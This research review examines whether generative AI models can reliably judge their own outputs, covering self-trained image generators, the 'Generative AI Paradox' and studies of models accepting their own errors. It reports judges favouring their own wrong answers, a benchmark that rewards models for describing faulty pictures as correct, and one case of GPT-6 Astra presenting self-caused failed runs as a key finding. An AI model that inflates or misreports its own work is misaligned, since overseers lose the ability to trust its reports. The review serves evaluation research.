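In SRUM, Jin and colleagues tested how much a generator gains from its own pictures alone by fine-tuning a copy of BAGEL on them without scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts involve idioms and scientific reasoning, the original model scored 43.82, the copy trained without scores 45.37 and the SRUM model 46.75. Just over half of SRUM's gain came without any judging. Since BAGEL drew the training pictures in think mode, the copy may have learned to produce without think mode some of what BAGEL could already produce with it. The scores mattered more on GenEval, where fine-tuning without them lowered BAGEL's average over the six categories from about 0.85 to 0.83, while SRUM kept it at 0.85.

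A second way to test what the self-judge adds is to replace it with another model. Hong and colleagues trained SUDER's image generation with rewards from CLIP, a much older model that measures how similar an image and a text are. CLIP's reward raised the average score across the six T2I-CompBench categories by 10.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the self-reward. Jin and colleagues note that metrics based on CLIP tend to treat a sentence as a bag of words and overlook how the words relate. If a judge with this weakness can produce 93% of the gain, most of the improvement didn't require the detailed comprehension that a unified model is supposed to bring.

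The comparison with larger judges supports the same conclusion. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B supplied SRUM's scores, BAGEL reached 88.01 in think mode, against 88.37 with its own. To explain this small advantage, Jin and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on saved pictures. BAGEL's scores correlated with the final evaluator's at 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the external judge's. A measure of how well the scores separate accepted pictures from rejected ones was 0.67 for BAGEL and −0.31 for the external judge. Taken at face value, the negative figure means that the external judge tended to prefer the rejected pictures. Yet external scoring produced about nine-tenths of the gain from BAGEL's own scores, which is hard to explain if the gain depends on accurate judgement.

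UniCorn's results were similarly insensitive to the choice of judge. When Han and colleagues had Qwen3-VL, a model with 235 billion parameters, construct the training data in BAGEL's place, scores rose by 0.6 points on TIIF and 2.3 points on OneIG, a broad test of image generation, but fell by 1 point on WISE. BAGEL's judgement may have been about as useful as that of the far larger model, or BAGEL may have been unable to learn much more from this kind of data, however good the judge.

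The content of the judgements did matter in *Ask, Solve, Generate*. Without the question-answering part of the reward, BLIP3-o's GenEval score stayed at its starting 84%. Training the solver, which acts as the judge, mattered less. The generator reached 86% with a frozen solver and 87% when the solver was trained alongside it.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a model gains more when its comprehension is further ahead of its generation. They applied GvU to a weaker version of X-Omni, whose understanding was slightly better than the regular version's (50.69 against 49.76 on MMT-Bench) but whose GenEval score was only 0.21. Its score rose by 138%, to about 0.50, while the regular version's rose by 19%. The larger gain fits the view that comprehension can supervise generation, although a model that starts at 0.21 also has more room to improve. The weaker version still finished well below the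 0.68 at which the regular one had started, even though its understanding was at least as good. Training on its own judgements therefore did not replace everything the regular version had gained from its earlier training.

### Who measured the gains

All five groups used at least one measure that the self-judge did not compute, which rules out the simplest failure, in which only the reward goes up. The clearest evidence comes from GvU, in which Pan and colleagues tested X-Omni at intervals over 12,000 training steps. Its scores on GenEval, DPG-Bench and GenEval++ rose along with the reward, and the run showed no sign of self-verifier capture.

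The measured gain can depend on the scoring method. SRUM improved BAGEL's score in standard mode by 4.4 points when Qwen2.5-VL did the scoring, but by 1.3 to 3.3 points, depending on the category, under traditional metrics on the same benchmark. Jin and colleagues reasonably prefer the Qwen figures because older metrics miss complex relations between objects. But a language model used as a judge in training and one used to score the results may share blind spots.

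Gains in counting also depended on the benchmark. On T2I-CompBench's number prompts, SRUM raised BAGEL's score by 8 points and UniCorn raised it by 13. On GenEval's counting prompts, SRUM raised it only from 81% to 83%, and the comparison table in *Ask, Solve, Generate* lists UniCorn at 80%, one point below the original BAGEL. Jin and colleagues report using Qwen2.5-VL to score all their generation benchmarks, so a change of scorer doesn't explain SRUM's smaller gain on GenEval. UniCorn's GenEval result is consistent with its paper's statement that the model still fails at counting.

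Starting scores also vary between papers. BAGEL's overall GenEval score before any self-training is 0.78 in the UniCorn paper, 0.81 in Pan and colleagues' comparison and 0.82 in *Ask, Solve, Generate*. The six category scores in the SRUM paper, which used Qwen to grade the images, average about 0.85. This 7-point spread is larger than any GenEval gain reported for BAGEL. UniCorn raises BAGEL's score from 0.78 to 0.82, the same score that *Ask, Solve, Generate* reports before self-training. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, but even there a 3-point gain from a single training run is open to doubt.

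UniCorn also introduces a benchmark, UniCycle, in which a model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about the picture. UniCorn raised BAGEL's score from 36.6 to 46.5. However, a separate language model checks the answers only against the prompt, not against the picture. If a model is asked for pink broccoli, draws it green and then says it is pink, the answer counts as correct. A model that describes its faulty pictures as matching the prompt can therefore score higher than one that describes them accurately. UniCorn's caption training may encourage this, because it teaches BAGEL to recover the prompt from its own pictures.

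None of the five papers includes a false-acceptance rate for the self-judge among its main results. The closest is the 0.58 correlation that Jin and colleagues report, but it doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, and it is measured against another model's judgements. *Ask, Solve, Generate* plots its internal scores against GenEval at successive points in training, and both rise. They could rise together even if the solver couldn't tell a right picture from a wrong one for the same prompt.

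To test their reward, Pan and colleagues deleted words for number, colour and position from the prompts, and the reward fell each time. They conclude that the reward tracks fine detail. However, the test changed the prompt and kept the picture. Phrases such as "on the left of" contain words that are easy to predict from grammar alone, so deleting them can lower the average probability even if the model ignores the picture. Keeping the prompt and swapping in a picture with the wrong number or colour would have tested this more directly.

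GvU and SUDER have no pass mark, so their equivalent of a false-acceptance rate is how often a wrong picture outscores a right one for the same prompt. UniCorn's judge scored about 40,000 pictures and required a score of at least 7 to keep a group, so people could label a sample of those pictures right or wrong and count how many of the wrong ones had reached 7.

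## The case that generation can outrun comprehension

The training methods in the last section all assume that a model recognises good pictures more reliably than it draws them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this pattern is typical of people but may not hold for generative models. People can usually tell a good summary from a bad one well before they can write a good one. A model trained to reproduce expert work may learn to do so without relying on an understanding of it, so its ability to generate could exceed its ability to understand.

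The formal version compares the model with people. Let g be a score for generation on a task t, and u a score for understanding. The hypothesis holds for that task if

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words, a person who generates as well as the model would understand better than it does, by more than a margin ε. West and colleagues require only that ε be "reasonably large". Different models may do the generating and the understanding.

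West and colleagues expect generation to outrun comprehension mainly because of the training objective. Generative training directly rewards a model for reproducing its examples, and understanding develops only as far as it helps with that. A language model also learns from a vast number of authors, so its output may have the style and structure of an expert's document but contain some wrong details. Because it has seen so many solved problems, it can often reuse a solution where a person would have to reason one out. West and colleagues also argue that developers have more economic incentive to build systems that generate well, because people find generation harder than understanding, which makes such systems worth more.

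### Picking the right answer from a list

West and colleagues tested the hypothesis in two ways. In "selective evaluation", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did each task twice, first writing an answer freely and then choosing one from a list. The tasks came from 13 language datasets covering summarising, dialogue, reading comprehension, common sense and logical inference. Crowd workers judged the written answers and did the multiple-choice version themselves. The experiments ran from July to September 2023, so the models are now more than three years old.

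The prediction was that a model would match or beat people at writing answers but do worse than people at picking the right answer from a set of options. At least one of the two models tested fitted this pattern on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did on 7.

The models did much worse when the wrong options were subtle. On XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones came from unrelated articles. When the wrong ones got only a few details wrong, its score fell to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while people stayed accurate.

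A score below chance suggests that something drew GPT-4 towards the wrong options. West and colleagues had GPT-4 write those options from source text in which they had swapped up to two names or other entities. A person had written the correct summary, so GPT-4 may have preferred text in its own style. Such a preference would also make a model less reliable at judging its own output, but it is a different fault from being unable to detect the error.

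For images, Midjourney generated the pictures, and CLIP and the similar OpenCLIP chose which of two matched a prompt. OpenCLIP was right every time when the wrong picture came from a different prompt. When the wrong picture came from the same prompt but contained a mistake, its accuracy fell to about 69%, against 50% for guessing. This harder task is close to what a model does when it ranks its own outputs, since they all come from one prompt.

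### Answering questions about the output

In the second design, "interrogative evaluation", a model answers questions about text it has generated. For example, GPT-4 writes an article to fit a given summary, then has to pick that summary from a list. The test used only texts that crowd workers had judged correct. Both GPT models still made frequent errors, and people did better on the same questions.

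In the image version, Midjourney drew pictures for 100 prompts and other models answered 1,871 questions about them, such as which objects were present and where. People answered 96% to 98% correctly, depending on the prompt set. The best version of BLIP-2, an open question-answering model, scored 85% to 91%. Microsoft's BingChat scored 80% to 87% and Google's Bard 56% to 74%. Both sometimes refused to answer when a picture contained people, so their figures cover fewer questions.

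The human side of this comparison is partly assumed. People answered questions about the models' output, but West and colleagues did not test how well people answer questions about their own writing or drawings. They assumed accuracy there would be close to perfect.

Some of the example errors are also debatable. In one GPT-4 story, a character named Sara "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures". GPT-4 later answered that she had discouraged the treasure hunt, and West and colleagues counted this as an error because the story never says so explicitly. Many human readers would have given the same answer.

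### A gap with people is not a gap within the model

The hypothesis is about how a model's comprehension compares with a person's, whereas a self-judge needs comprehension good enough to catch its own generator's errors. Suppose a model draws 80% of prompts correctly and judges 88% of pictures correctly, while a person who draws equally well judges 97% correctly. The person's comprehension score is nine points higher, so the hypothesis holds for any margin smaller than that, yet the model still judges better than it draws. West and colleagues could therefore be right about people and models, and Han and colleagues could still be right that the understanding branch can help train the generation branch. Testing the second claim directly means comparing the two abilities within one model, as Wang and colleagues did with BAGEL.

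The image results show how much the two questions differ. OpenCLIP's overall score in this table is the average of its scores on easy and hard pairs.

| Prompt set | Midjourney draws it correctly | OpenCLIP, all pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs | People, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 81.7% | 63.5% | 85.7% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 85.3% | 70.8% | 98.6% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71.2% | 84.5% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
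| DrawBench | 62.6% | 84.5% | 69.1% | 100% |

Comprehension is ahead of generation on three of the four sets when all pairs are counted, but only on DrawBench when the count is limited to hard pairs. Neither comparison is quite fair, because OpenCLIP could get half its answers right by guessing, and Midjourney had four attempts at each prompt. West and colleagues note that the image models' generation lagged behind their discrimination. OpenCLIP and Midjourney are also separate models that share no weights, so the results don't show how a unified model would judge its own pictures. Separate models were used because image generators at the time were weak at understanding.

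A further problem is that West and colleagues did not ask people to draw. They assumed, surely correctly, that an average person could not match Midjourney's stylistic quality, but they scored Midjourney on whether the picture matched the prompt. Most people could draw a recognisable green bus next to a yellow tree. If people would beat Midjourney's 63% on DrawBench with crude but correct drawings, the comparison fails the formula's condition that the person generates no better than the model.

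By contrast, in one of the paper's language tests, GPT-4 was often better at checking its text than at writing it. It had to write under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word and "beach" as the seventh, and then check whether it had complied. West and colleagues suggest that precise constraints are easy to judge but hard to satisfy. However, a precise constraint doesn't guarantee a good check. Janus-Pro accepted nearly all its wrong images on counting prompts, even though image prompts that specify numbers and positions look like the kind of task where a model should judge its own work well.

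### Grading answers to questions the judge can answer

A model that knows the answer to a question should be able to grade other answers to it. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) tested this with 905 trivia questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 each answered the questions, then graded answers from the other models and from Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model. The researchers marked every answer by hand.

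GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and graded 80% of answers correctly. GPT-3.5 answered 79% correctly and graded 62% correctly. PaLM-2 was better at grading (70%) than at answering (66%). Most of GPT-4's shortfall in grading came from Vicuna's answers, more than half of which were wrong. GPT-4 graded the other two models' answers correctly 87% to 88% of the time, about as often as it answered correctly itself. A judge that tends to accept answers will look accurate as long as most of them are right.

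Oh and colleagues also counted the grading errors on questions that the judge had itself answered correctly. Their counts give the two error rates separately:

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Wrong answers it accepted | Right answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 20% | 21% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 84% | 9% |

PaLM-2 accepted 84% of wrong answers to questions it had just answered correctly, and 89% of right answers to questions it had failed. The second figure is weak evidence that it can recognise answers it couldn't produce, because it accepted most answers whether they were right or wrong. Vicuna often added new questions after an answer, which may have made its answers harder to grade, so the acceptance rates might be lower on cleaner text.

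These judges mostly graded other models' answers. When grading their own correct answers, GPT-4 failed to mark 7.7% as correct, PaLM-2 about 4% and GPT-3.5 18%, mostly because they answered "I don't know". These figures measure how often a model rejects its own correct answers, but not how often it accepts its own wrong ones.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) tested ranking by having language models choose among answers they had generated themselves. In 54 of 56 experiments, they did not do significantly better by choosing than by generating an answer. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo, did slightly better by choosing on nearly every task. If this carried over to images, having the understanding branch pick the best of ten candidates would help less than its test scores might suggest.

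### Whether models recognise their own examples

A model can also fail to recognise whether text it has just written on request is an example of a given concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases where the model's answer disagrees with what it was asked to produce, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the score expected from guessing.

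The overall score was 0.22, which means disagreement in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself in nearly a third of cases. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. Both did worse in another test, where Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions based on a general knowledge test, answer them either correctly or with a deliberate error, and then grade the answers. o3-mini's grade conflicted with the kind of answer it had been told to write in about 33% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 25%.

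When a model's generation and comprehension disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one was wrong. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly reports that they don't. Here the model comprehends better than it generates, which is what a developer would want from a self-judge.

The same paper's main benchmark also has mixed results. Models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time when generating an example. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is higher, at 55%, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the raw rate of about 28% to allow for guessing. On raw accuracy, the models classified better than they generated.

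*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-recognition test to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.89 when a model wrote a valid example and then checked it, so this part of the problem has largely gone away. Agreement was 0.67 for deliberately invalid examples. It was no better than chance when models wrote a correct answer with a step missing from the reasoning and then judged whether the reasoning was incomplete.

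That last failure is the most relevant to self-judging, because the output looks right and the fault is an omission. Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more self-consistent models reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This pattern comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. Still, it adds to the evidence that a generator and judge can agree and both be wrong.

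### Speaking and listening

The broadest recent comparison mostly contradicts the idea that models generate better than they comprehend. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested 14 models as speakers, producing suitable responses, and as listeners, judging them. The three tasks were rejecting a false assumption in a question, choosing between words such as "the" and "a" to suit what the context takes for granted, and completing a logical deduction. Most models were better at judging responses than at producing them. On one set of false assumptions, Mistral-7B rejected 2% as a speaker but judged over 30% of responses correctly as a listener.

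Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because the listener prompt stated the false assumption while the speaker had to detect it unaided. The word-choice task is more even, since speakers chose between two words and listeners between two verdicts. On that task too, several smaller models did much better as listeners than as speakers.

The exceptions are among the strongest models. On word choice, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 spoke perfectly but scored 14 and 18 points lower as listeners, and on deduction GPT-4.1 scored 28 points lower as a listener. (Claude appears to show a large gap on deduction as well, but the scoring program could read the format of only 5% of its verdicts.) A model that speaks perfectly can't listen better than it speaks, so some reversals are bound to appear as generation improves. But that ceiling doesn't explain a 14-point gap, and a developer who trusted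 GPT-5's verdicts because its own word choices were flawless would have accepted a wrong verdict about one time in seven.

Sieker and Zarrieß then checked whether correct judgment and correct generation go together on individual items. For GPT-4o, they did on false assumptions. In one dataset, it produced correct output on 97% of the items it had judged correctly and on 3% of the rest. On word choice the relation was reversed, with correct output on 64% of the items it had judged correctly and on 100% of the rest. A correct judgment of an item is therefore not reliable evidence that the model could have produced the right output.

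### Newer models and harder errors

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five recent models on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Each model had to make a new pair that follows the rule and, separately, say which of five given pairs follow it. Four of the five did better at making pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 88.0% of puzzles when generating and 75.9% when classifying, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 78.9% and 71.5%. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with 77.2% when generating and 83.8% when classifying.

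This looks like the paradox in current models, but the scoring favours generation. A model must judge all five pairs correctly to pass the classification test, so a model that is 95% accurate on each pair would pass about 77% of the time. When generating, it can choose the simplest pair that works, and Beger and colleagues note that models often did.

On the older, public puzzles, the models rejected 2% to 6% of valid pairs and accepted 8% to 31% of wrong answers that people had given. On 50 new puzzles, they accepted 47% to 71% of the human errors. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 47%, but accepted almost none of the errors that a program had introduced. West and colleagues' result with subtle wrong options therefore still holds in 2026. A judge can catch nearly all crude errors and still miss nearly half of those that come from a plausible attempt at the task, which are the kind a good generator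 is likely to make.

Knowing the rule didn't fully prevent this. Beger and colleagues also had each model write a program for the rule. On public puzzles where the program worked on the original examples, GPT-5.4 still misjudged about 3% of pairs and MiniMax M2.5 about 17%.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) provides the best evidence against the paradox because it tests the proposed cause. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using only sentences that stated each fact. If generative training builds generation first, the models should have been able to produce a fact before they could verify it. Instead, models in all four families could verify the facts before they could produce them. Generation caught up as training continued, but fell much further than verification when the models then learned unrelated material.

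Improving what a model produces does not always seem to teach it to reject what it produced before. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models to give a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both when judging. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that retraining Janus-Pro's generator corrected some of its judge's false acceptances.

For images, *GENIUS* (2026) also suggests that comprehension is ahead of generation. It turned drawing tasks into questions about the same material, and unified models often correctly described what the picture should contain but failed to draw it.

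A lead in comprehension can be useful when a model has only half learned a set of facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right one 50% of the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones. At those rates, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores in that test. GPT-5.4 already rates its own wrong scores as likely, so it may accept far more than 12% of them.

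## The case that a model misses its own errors

The third position is that GPT-5.4 may catch wrong basketball scores written by researchers but miss the ones it writes itself. On this view, reliable supervision depends on whether the judge errs on different cases from the generator, and scoring higher on comprehension than on generation doesn't show that it does.

Suppose a model draws 100 pictures and gets 80 right, and its judge reaches the correct verdict on 85. Comprehension is five points ahead, but the judge's usefulness depends on where its 15 mistakes fall:

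| Where the 15 mistakes fall | Right pictures rejected | Wrong pictures accepted | Share of accepted pictures that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on right pictures | 15 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 65 of 65 (100%) |
| Evenly across all pictures | 12 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 68 of 71 (96%) |
| Mostly on wrong pictures | 2 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 78 of 91 (86%) |

In the bottom row, a judge that is 85% accurate passes 65% of its generator's errors. The lead is the same in every row because

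judge's accuracy − generator's accuracy = (wrong outputs rejected − right outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs

The judge in the bottom row rejects 7 wrong pictures and 2 right ones, a difference of 5 in 100. Any judge that rejects more wrong outputs than right ones is "ahead" of its generator, even if it misses most errors.

The two sets of mistakes can easily coincide, as the example of the sweetgum in winter showed.

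### Six models judging their own answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SRUM) measured this in six vision-language models, which take images and text but return only text. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA). In a fresh conversation, the same model then received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. A language model marked the answers against the datasets' reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100.

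On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations.

The models were not much more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Their figures imply that the models accepted about 81% of right answers. In one large sample, the models answered 41% of questions correctly. If answers were filtered at these two acceptance rates, only about 45% of those kept would be correct.

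### Whose errors a judge accepts

A lenient judge would accept many wrong answers whoever wrote them. To find out whether authorship matters, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge every one, without naming the model that wrote it. They then fitted a statistical model to the 122,364 verdicts. In outline:

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = judge's general leniency + how acceptable that generator's errors are + dataset + own-error term

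The own-error term measures own-error dependence, a judge's extra tendency to accept a wrong answer that it wrote itself. This term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and other terms adjust for individual questions and answers. Odds here are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection.

All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. If a judge would accept a wrong answer from another model half the time, these ratios imply that it would accept the answer 70% to 90% of the time if it were its own. If it would accept the other model's answer only 15% of the time, the range is 29% to 60%. A judge can therefore reject most of other models' errors and still accept most of its own.

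Part of this may be self-preference, a model's general tendency to favour its own output whether it is right or wrong. If a judge overrates its right and wrong answers equally, a developer can compensate by raising the pass mark, and the bias cancels out when the judge ranks several of its own outputs. But if the judge overrates only its errors, they move up the ranking, and a higher pass mark rejects more right answers along with the wrong ones.

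Jin and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
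| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The models' average bonus for their own answers is 17.6 points when the answer is wrong and 10.5 when it is right, so more than half of the bonus for errors also appears on right answers. The remaining 7.1 points are statistically significant on average, but they come from Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT. Judges already accept most right answers, which leaves less room for a bonus on them. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, the difference was not significant for any single model. There is therefore strong evidence that these models favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that they favour their own errors in particular.

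### Two explanations that failed

The judge's false acceptances don't seem to come from ignoring the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and type of question. If the judge had been ignoring the image when it accepted wrong answers, it should have repeated those acceptances after the swap much more often than its correct ones. It repeated them slightly less often, 66.4% against 70.4%. The test is imperfect, because a similar scan may show the same finding. Marking the relevant region of the image didn't clearly help either, since it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4.

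Another possible reason is that seeing a proposed answer sways the judge. The researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or made a compatible one 79.0% of the time. In a follow-up on 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct. When the models accepted an answer because the two attempts agreed, they accepted about 90% of wrong answers, which is worse than asking for a verdict directly. *Ask, Solve, Generate* reports a similar problem, in which its solver gave the same wrong answer under seven different wordings.

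In a small experiment on 40 images, five models checked claims like "the marked region is left of the image's midline". They were right in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when told the region's vertical position, which is irrelevant to a left-or-right question, and 57% when told its horizontal position, which settles it. This suggests that the models had lacked relevant evidence, since irrelevant information didn't help. But 57% is still a poor score when the prompt contains the deciding fact, so these models also have trouble using evidence once they have it.

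### Asking a narrower question

MirageCheck, the repair that Jin and colleagues propose, rechecks only the answers that the judge has accepted. It uses fresh calls to the same model:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which produces a rival.
2. In the Contrast step, it sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what would tell them apart.
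3. In the Measure step, it sees the image and that question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, it sees the record and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the record supports. The acceptance stands only if this is the original.

Suppose a model counts two nodules on a scan, then three when run again. Contrast might generate the question "How many separate round spots are visible?" Measure would then answer it without access to the two earlier counts.

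MirageCheck cut false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with self-grounded verification, the best existing method, in which the model writes down what it sees before reading the answer it must judge. The table uses the paper's results by model, which match the 14.6, but the paper's results by dataset imply a cut of 19.4 points. The middle column follows from the balanced accuracy figures, and the last column assumes that 41% of answers are right before filtering.

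| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 71% | 81% | 45% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59% | 74% | 47% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 50% |

MirageCheck does more than make the judge stricter. On PMC-VQA, it raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. But MirageCheck rejects more than a third of correct answers, about half of the answers it accepts are still wrong, and it needs around nine model calls per answer.

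Asking the narrow question seems to matter more than hiding which answer was the original. Without Contrast, the false acceptance rate on a subset of PathVQA rose from 53% to 72%. When the researchers revealed the original answer's identity during Bind, the rate rose by about one point, which could be chance.

A better question can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On MedXpert-QA, which demands expert reasoning, balanced accuracy was about 52% with or without MirageCheck, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The method also has no disagreement to turn into a question if the model's rival answer repeats the error exactly.

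Jin and colleagues also used the verdicts as feedback, letting each model revise its answer over up to five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with plain verdicts but finished at 41.3% with MirageCheck, which prevented the drop but produced almost no improvement. With MirageCheck, the share of initially wrong answers that were falsely accepted at least once fell from 88% to 43%, but for MedGemma, the model with the highest odds ratio, that share rose on three of the five datasets.

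The 71% figure is probably too high for ordinary pictures. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. The six models in the main study are also all small. They answer in text, so answering a question and checking the answer are nearly the same task. Drawing a red cake and checking the drawing are less alike, and in BAGEL the two tasks use mostly separate weights. That might make the generator's errors and the judge's less correlated, although BAGEL also misses many of its own errors.

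### The same error in two places

Wrong answers from two models usually differ in content as well as authorship. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the content fixed by planting one error in two places. In one version, the error appeared in the user's message. In the other, it appeared in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

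blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a fall from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models could often fix the same error in the user's message.

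Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by an average of 89.3% without any training. Tsui traces the problem to chat models' training examples, which are mostly polished answers with almost no corrections. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

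This result is more hopeful than *Verification Mirage*, but it covers planted errors. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught those errors in their own output, while the rest may reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use it. A unified model that sees its picture in a fresh conversation already receives it as outside input, so it should avoid much of the blind spot that "Wait" repairs, but most of its natural errors would remain.

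### Stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-verification on much harder material. Its 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematical experts labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect.

In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. This may be because Gemini's errors are harder to catch, rather than because they are its own, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. All three judges found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Unlike the results in *Verification Mirage*, these raw rates are not adjusted for such differences in difficulty. Gemini showed a clearer sign of self-preference on correct steps, accepting 93% of its own and 85% of GPT-5's.

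Pandit and colleagues also found that all three models were more accurate at checking their own steps than at writing them, which they take as grounds for optimism about verification. The result fits the first position, but the comparison is a weak test. By the formula given earlier in this section, it shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 passed even though it labelled the great majority of steps as correct.

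Newer models still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a clear example of a missed error from an earlier round of the same project. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. One case can't show whether a different model would have caught the flaw, but it shows how a mistake in the work can carry over into the assessment of it.

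### Authorship or plausibility

A judge might accept its own errors simply because they are plausible. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), using Google's Gemma 3 27B and 1,929 trivia questions. Gemma judged its own answers and three kinds of wrong answer written by GPT-4o. The prompt attributed every answer to "the candidate", so it didn't identify Gemma as the author of any of them.

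| Wrong answer | Share Gemma accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible alternative | 31% |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on how plausible an answer is, not just on who wrote it. The drop from 31% to 2% supports this conclusion, because GPT-4o wrote all of those answers.

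The gap between 59% and 31% is harder to interpret, because it may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from Gemma treating its own work differently. Gemma had answered most of the questions correctly, so it usually knew the right answer when it saw one of GPT-4o's wrong ones. Its own errors, by definition, fall only on questions it got wrong. When Gemma replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own errors in the main experiment.

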